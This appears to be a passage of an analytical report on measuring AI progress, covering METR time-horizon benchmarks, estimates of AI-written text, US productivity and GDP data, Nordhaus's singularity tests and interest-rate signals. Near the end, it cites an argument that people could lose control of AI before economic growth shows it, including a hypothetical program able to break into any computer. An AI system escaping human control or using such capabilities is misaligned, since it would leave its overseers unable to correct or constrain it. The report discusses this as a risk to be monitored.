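| Growth changes by 0.5 points a month | 11 | 17 |

These numbers are too low for reliable detection. With exactly this many observations, the test would find a real change of the stated size only about half the time. Choosing the date of the break after looking at the data also makes false alarms more likely.

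METR estimated an acceleration in Anthropic's index of model capabilities, but about 30% of it disappears in dprkay's version, which allows for a jump at Mythos and leaves out the Sonnet models. The index has one data point per model and only a year of data after the break, so either analysis could be right.

### A plateau in AI-written text

Growth could slow because people have stopped adopting AI, because the measure no longer works, or because something has run out. For the share of text written with AI, the cause could be either of the first two.

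Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated this share in several large collections of documents from January 2022 to September 2024. The estimated share surged a few months after ChatGPT's release, then grew much more slowly from mid-to-late 2023.

| Collection | Early reading | After the surge | Latest reading |
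|---|---|---|---|
| US consumers' complaints about financial companies | 1.5% (false alarms) | 15.3% (August 2023) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 2–3% (false alarms) | 24.3% (December 2023) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| United Nations press releases | 3.1% (early 2023) | 10.1% (third quarter of 2023) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

Newswire's figures leveled off, but the UN's share grew by more than a third in the last year. Job advertisements from small firms also seemed to level off, though those data ended in October 2023, only about three months after the peak.

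Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. Perhaps most people who wanted to write with AI were already doing so, or perhaps newer models wrote text that was harder to detect. Suppose the true share of AI text rose from 20% to 30% while the proportion of it that a detector caught fell from 90% to 60%. The detector would report 18% both times.

The latest figures for the web show no plateau. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and estimates that about 24% contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for the detectors' false alarms and misses. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

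Yet they also cite research by the company Graphite, which found that AI's share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be true, because one figure covers all existing pages and the other only new ones. Suppose a web has 1,000 pages, and 200 new pages replace the oldest 200 every year. AI writes 10% of the new pages in the first year, 30% in the second and 50% from then on. Its share of all pages is then 2%, 8%, 18%, 28% and 38% in the first five years. That share rises much faster in years 3 to 5 than in years 1 and 2, even though AI's share of new pages stays at 50% from year 3. So the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found doesn't rule out a plateau in the use of AI to write new pages.

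Averages can also hide differences between groups. AI text had reached 27.5% of pages on the least-connected sites, such as small local businesses' sites, but 11.6% on the most central ones. In medical research, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found AI text in 2.7% of 7,251 articles published since January 2022, and the monthly share was generally still rising.

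### A benchmark that ran out of hard tasks

METR's time horizons are a clear case of a measure reaching its own limit. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI system has an even chance of success. To find it, METR fits a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The horizon is the time at which the log-odds are zero. If α is 8, β is 1 and time is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸, or 256 minutes. This model would succeed at 88% of tasks that take people 64 minutes and 12% of those that take 1,024 minutes.

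METR can locate the halfway point only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January. Only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes.

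METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that Claude Mythos Preview was added to METR's public chart on May 8, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR thought Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic. The old chart ended with Mythos Preview because METR no longer had enough hard tasks, while the models kept improving. A benchmark scored in percent would have flattened near 100% instead, which could easily look like a slowdown in AI.

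METR released a new version in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and exponential progress continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. This creates the opposite measurement problem, because if every model scores zero, the test can't show whether the latest failures were closer to success than earlier ones.

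Benchmark results can also keep rising while progress on ordinary work is slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Real projects are messier than benchmark tasks, which could explain a constant gap but not a growing one. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, though, and staff may have given the models harder work as they improved.

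### A limit that really binds

At the software firms that Chen and Stratton followed, coding agents led to more code but not to significantly more finished tasks. Reviewers' time already seems to limit how much these firms finish, so better tools for writing code won't help them much until reviewing gets faster.

Adding more of the scarce input is a good way to confirm a limit of this kind. If a firm adds reviewers and finishes more tasks, reviewing was the limit. If a benchmark has run out of hard tasks, adding some will separate the best models again, even if the models have not changed. If a detector misses some AI text, a better one will raise the estimated share of AI text, even in documents already published.

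A limit that has not mattered so far may still matter later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that additional AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's research without being held back by scarce computing power. This rules out the view that scarce computing power would prevent even a doubling. But Davidson had always thought it more plausible that computing power would become a bottleneck later, and the new evidence hardly bears on that. Similarly, the first few years in the table of two ceilings fit either ceiling.

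### The seven-month doubling that sped up

Expecting a trend to continue unchanged can be just as wrong as expecting it to flatten. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR was fairly confident only that the rate was between one and four doublings a year, but people usually quoted the seven-month figure.

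Progress soon outpaced one doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 60 minutes by METR's revised measure. At that rate, the best model nine months later should have reached about 146 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, reached 320 minutes, and even the low end of its uncertainty range was above 146.

The size of the speedup depends on the starting date. In its January 2026 revision, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last figure is slightly more than four doublings a year, just outside METR's original range. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Coding had progressed faster than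 they expected.

Some of the change came from how it was measured. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up.

The scale may also exaggerate progress in parts of its range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the models that followed it improved through this easier range, which would have made progress look faster. But this effect can't explain the rise from one hour to more than five during 2025, because difficulty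 increases fairly steadily with length above 30 minutes.

Other errors in the measure seem to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to faster people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

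The faster pace might still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* considers a case in which horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven. From then on, they would be about ten times as long as if the old trend had never changed. The speedup would therefore be a level effect, although it would have looked like a growth effect for those two years.

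## What GDP and productivity statistics show

American workers' output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much of the increase comes from AI. In November 2026, Carollo and three colleagues on the Federal Reserve's staff reviewed the economy-wide evidence. They attribute most of the recent increase to causes that were at work before generative AI spread, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

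### The Federal Reserve staff review

In a Federal Reserve review, the clearest evidence of AI's effect is in investment. Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to a Chinese news report on the review, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). In the review's middle scenario, data-centre investment reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion, or over 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027. Shortages could delay this, as some of the gas turbines that generate power for data centres now take more than five years to arrive instead of two.

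This spending has pushed up prices. Consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years. Software prices also rose, perhaps because companies charged customers for new AI features. Carollo and colleagues think these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Higher productivity should eventually lower costs, but the researchers can't yet see that happening.

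The effect on jobs is small and mixed. One study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to that of older workers in the same occupations and workers in less exposed ones. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing staff. These occupations account for a limited share of total employment, so the change has had little effect on the national figures.

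Timing is the main reason to look for earlier causes of the productivity pickup. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) dates the faster growth from the first quarter of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In September 2023, only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. If those firms made 3.7% of all output, their productivity would have had to rise by 27% to add one percentage point to national productivity growth.

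Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics offers two other explanations in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026). He says businesses have invested heavily in equipment and research, and many workers who found better jobs after the pandemic have stayed and become more skilled. Some of the new equipment is presumably for AI, so his first explanation doesn't rule out AI as a contributor.

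### The latest productivity figures

Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June, before an unusually strong third quarter. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% that quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. The Bureau had first estimated an annual rate of 3.6%. The revised rate is equivalent to a 1.2% rise within the quarter. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

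Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the pickup has only returned growth to its long-run pace.

Output per hour can also rise because people and machines are busier. If a restaurant fills its empty tables, each cook serves more customers an hour without learning a better way to cook. The San Francisco Fed adjusts for this by estimating how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, and subtracting the change from total factor productivity growth. The table gives annual rates from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*.

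| Growth, business sector | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Total factor productivity | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% | 1.1% |
| Intensity of use | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Adjusted total factor productivity | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% | −0.4% |

Over these four quarters, output per hour grew by 2.0%. Busier workers and machines contributed 1.5 percentage points, and adjusted total factor productivity subtracted 0.4. The remaining 0.9 came mostly from more equipment for each hour of work. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* similarly concluded in May that workers had better tools but the economy had not yet become more efficient overall.

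The negative figure has several possible explanations other than firms losing know-how. Intensity of use is hard to estimate, and single-quarter figures are volatile. New chips also count as an input as soon as firms install them, even if they bring in little revenue at first. And firms that are reorganising around AI could be in the dip of the productivity J-curve. The adjusted series therefore doesn't support the view that AI has already made the economy more efficient, but it is only weak evidence that AI never will.

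### How data centres raise GDP

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. GDP is the sum

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $50 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $50 million, so GDP rises by $50 million. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports. Data-centre investment equal to 2% of GDP would therefore directly contribute about 1% of GDP.

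Spending on buildings and equipment adds to growth only while it is rising. According to 金融界, Morgan Stanley expects large cloud companies to spend $946 billion on them in 2026, $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. That is a rise of about $710 billion in 2027 but only $110 billion in 2028. Some of the spending will be outside the United States, but the boost to American growth would still almost disappear in 2028, even though spending would be at a record. The boost would be a level effect, and it could be over before most firms had learned to use AI well.

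Data centres may also displace other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing's share has fallen while spending on computers has risen. If the builders and electricians working on data centres would otherwise have built homes, their move changes the mix of what the economy produces more than the total amount.

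Once a data centre opens, it can also raise output per hour, because a few dozen employees may run equipment that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But most of that revenue comes from the equipment, which counts as an input in total factor productivity. AI raises productivity in the wider economy only when the customers who rent the computers use them to produce more value than the rental costs.

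### The computer boom of 1995 to 2004

The last productivity boom was large but temporary. Business output per hour grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. After the nine years of faster growth, it was about 17% higher than it would have been at 1.5% a year. Between early 2023 and mid-2026 it grew by 2.5% a year, which left it about 3% higher than growth of 1.5% would have.

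People took years to recognise the boom. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected that the official figures were missing a rise in productivity, but most economists were not convinced until around the end of the decade. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed see a possible parallel, writing that an AI boom may "only become clear in retrospect" (quoted in Bove 2026, *Fortune*).

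Faster productivity growth takes years to recognize because quarterly figures vary so much. In the San Francisco Fed's table, quarterly growth in output per hour has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If that is typical and each quarter's error is independent, growth has to be one percentage point faster for 16 quarters before the difference is twice its standard error. That is four years, about as long as the current pickup has lasted.

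Revisions add to the delay. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025. The output figures didn't change, so measured productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The starting date also affects measured growth. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) thinks the pandemic rise and fall in productivity was probably mostly a measurement problem. Growth measured from the end of that episode may look stronger than it was.

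The boom faded in the mid-2000s, a few years before the 2008 financial crisis. By the 2010s, according to Syverson, growth was about half as fast as during the boom. Output stayed at its higher level, so computers produced a level effect that took about nine years.

### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, doubts that AI will achieve even that. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that computers speeded up calculation and access to information, which people could mostly trust. A spreadsheet can start from wrong numbers but doesn't invent arithmetic. AI produces finished text and code that can be wrong in convincing ways, so someone who knows the subject has to check it. Frey calls this cost the "verification tax":

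net gain = time saved on producing a draft − time spent making sure it is right

Frey cites Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which filed an emergency court motion containing citations that AI had made up. The opposing lawyers found the errors. Frey also expects the burden of checking AI's work to grow. If firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check those drafts.

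Checking AI's work surely uses up some of the time it saves. Reviewers at software firms have become a bottleneck, and scientists spend much of the time they save on checking. But the total gain can still be large. Suppose a task that used to take ten hours now takes one hour with AI and six hours of checking, a saving of 30%. If half of all work were like this, the same output would take 15% fewer hours, and output per hour would rise by about 18%, slightly more than in the computer boom. If checking took nine hours, there would be no gain. Frey's conclusion therefore depends on how long checking takes and how much of the economy AI can help with, both of which can change. AI can already do some of the checking in programming and mathematics, but much less of it in law or medicine.

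Frey's statistical evidence is weaker. He compares headline growth in output per hour of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025 with a San Francisco Fed figure of 0.2%, which he presents as a cleaner measure of the same thing. But the 1.8% is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, while the 0.2% covers a full year. The San Francisco Fed figure is also for total factor productivity, which, unlike output per hour, excludes the benefit of additional equipment.

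### The case that the gain is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who described the J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. Revised figures showed that firms had added far fewer jobs in 2025 than statisticians first thought, but output had held up. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% that year, almost twice its average over the previous decade.

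Faster growth alone doesn't show that AI caused it, so it helps to look at which industries improved. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the information sector's productivity has risen unusually fast since generative AI arrived, well ahead of the economy as a whole. We would expect early gains there because the sector includes software companies. But it also includes firms that sell AI and cloud computing, and their rising sales would lift the figure even if their customers gained nothing. The sector is also small. If it makes up about 5% of the economy and its productivity growth rose by six percentage points, that would add only 0.3 percentage points to national growth.

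Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), two economists at the Kansas City Fed, found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that, across all industries, those using more AI had faster productivity growth, but this explained little of the national pickup. The gains were also concentrated. When they added up industries' contributions from lowest to highest, the total stayed below zero until they had included about 64% of the economy, so the whole net increase came from the remaining 36% or so. In the years before the pandemic, growth was slower but more widely shared.

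Workers' reports suggest a larger role for AI. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, workers said in May 2026 that AI saved them 2.2% of all work hours. Output per hour was 3% above its slow path, and AI would account for about two thirds of that gap if workers had turned all the saved time into extra output.

The true share is probably smaller, since people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them and may not spend all of the saved time working. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that executives also perceive larger gains than their firms' figures show. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. A contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point a year would fit most of this evidence. That would be a real gain, but too small to distinguish from the effects of other causes in the national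 statistics.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Even a confirmed AI boom could be another step change like the one computers produced. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for a singularity, by which he meant a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computers can do more and more of what people do.

In his model, this requires an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1. It can happen in production, if computers can easily replace workers, or in consumption, if people readily switch to digital goods as these get cheaper. On the production side, the constant-elasticity function implies that

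wages ∝ (output per worker)^(1/σ)

labour's share of income ∝ (output per worker)^(1/σ − 1)

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25 and output per worker rises tenfold, wages rise 6.3-fold. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 38% because capital's income rises faster. Such a takeoff should therefore make wages grow faster while workers receive a shrinking share of total income.

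The table compares the tests with recent US figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the San Francisco Fed, the Minneapolis Fed, and Carollo and colleagues.

| Measure | What a takeoff implies | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | Faster than in the 2010s, but near its average since 1947 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 |
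| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Capital grew 3.0% and output 2.4% in the year to mid-2026 |
| Computers' share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Five companies' data-centre spending may be almost a fifth of private investment by 2027 |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | Memory chips and other data-centre equipment have become more expensive |
| Wages | Grow faster and faster | Hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7% in a year |
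| Spending on digital goods | Takes a growing share | Technology is about 15% of output but 7% of consumption |

Nordhaus found that most of the tests failed. Capital's share of income and computers' share of capital had moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that he estimated a singularity was at least about a century away. Consumers had not shifted their spending towards the products whose prices fell fastest, a result we would expect from Baumol's effect.

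His data ended before generative AI, and the same two tests now look more favourable to a takeoff. But labour's share of income had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, and it can fall for reasons other than machines replacing people. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, told Marketplace that pay is growing but inflation is eroding it. The measure also counts spending to replace worn-out equipment as capital income, so if data centres replace their chips every few years, capital's share rises even when the owners of capital are no better off. Korinek and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which labour's share falls by about 15 percentage points by 2030. A fall that large would be much harder to explain in these ways.

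Wages and equipment prices most clearly fail to show a takeoff. Rising chip prices could still fit the early part of one, when demand grows faster than factories can expand. But in Nordhaus's model, falling computer prices drive growth, so prices would have to start falling again before the takeoff could go far.

### Whether GDP would show a takeoff in time

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues against waiting for such figures. His 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, said that people could lose the ability to control what AI does before economic growth accelerates at all. A company could gain enormous power from AI it didn't sell. A program that could break into any computer, for example, would add almost nothing to GDP until someone used it, and might reduce GDP afterwards.

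The delays could be long even without secrecy. Under Ho and Whitfill's average estimates, software progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after AI research was fully automated. If a laboratory fully automated its AI research in January 2027, it would reach that pace in mid-2028. If its customers then needed a year to get much use from the new models, the economic effect would appear in mid-2029. Publishing the statistics would add little to the delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to release its first productivity figures for the last quarter of 2026 on February 4, about five weeks after the quarter ends.

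Kokotajlo is right that ordinary GDP growth is almost no evidence against a takeoff in AI research, but it is strong evidence that no takeoff has reached the whole economy. A one-point rise in productivity growth takes years to detect, but a ten-point rise would stand out within a quarter or two, since the usual variation is only about two points. Strong growth is not a reliable sign of a takeoff in AI research either, because data-centre construction could produce it without any acceleration in research.

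### Interest rates and the price of chips

In February, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly said in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that transformations take time and that monetary policymakers need to look for early indicators in the data and in businesses. One possible indicator is what companies tell investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls. These calls take place every quarter, but executives have good reasons to mention AI whether or not it is helping productivity.

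Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, are harder to talk up because investors put money behind their beliefs. A standard formula links them to expected growth:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

Here ρ measures people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If investors became certain of 2% growth for five years and 10% for the next five, average expected growth would be 6%, and the ten-year real rate would rise to 7%.

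Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates should also rise if investors expect AI to kill everyone, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. They took the low long-term rates at the time as a sign that investors expected neither outcome soon.

But the signal is weak when investors are unsure. If they gave the fast scenario a 10% chance, the ten-year rate would rise by only about 0.4 points, which larger government deficits could also cause. Demand for loans to build data centres also raises rates, even if nobody expects growth to take off. Alisdair McKay and Cristina Arellano, economists at the Minneapolis Fed, think AI is pushing real rates up but that weak housing investment and other changes have offset much of the effect. Arellano adds that growth concentrated in technology may affect rates less because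 it does little for consumption. Investors can also be wrong. Few forecasters expected AI research to speed up as much as it did in 2026, and there is little reason to think bond traders did.

The rental price of AI chips depends less on distant forecasts, because a company rents a chip for what it can do now. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and can run an AI system that does work worth $90 an hour. Companies would compete for chips until the rent approached $90, or until there was so much AI work that the price of that work fell towards $3 an hour. Low rents could therefore mean either that AI can't yet do much valuable work or that it does so much that another hour of it is worth little. Falling prices for AI services, together with fast growth in their use, would suggest the second.

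A rise in chip rents, such as the 30% increase over four months that Todd reported in the spring, is also ambiguous. Shortages of memory and electricity raise the price of computing regardless of what AI can do. If a shortage is the main cause, the number of chips in use should grow slowly while rents rise. If chips are becoming more valuable, rents should stay high even as companies install many more of them.

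A takeoff could also begin on chips that an AI company never rents out, though its customers might still notice. If an hour of computing became worth far more in research than in sales, the company would have a reason to raise its prices or limit customers' use of its models to keep more chips for itself.
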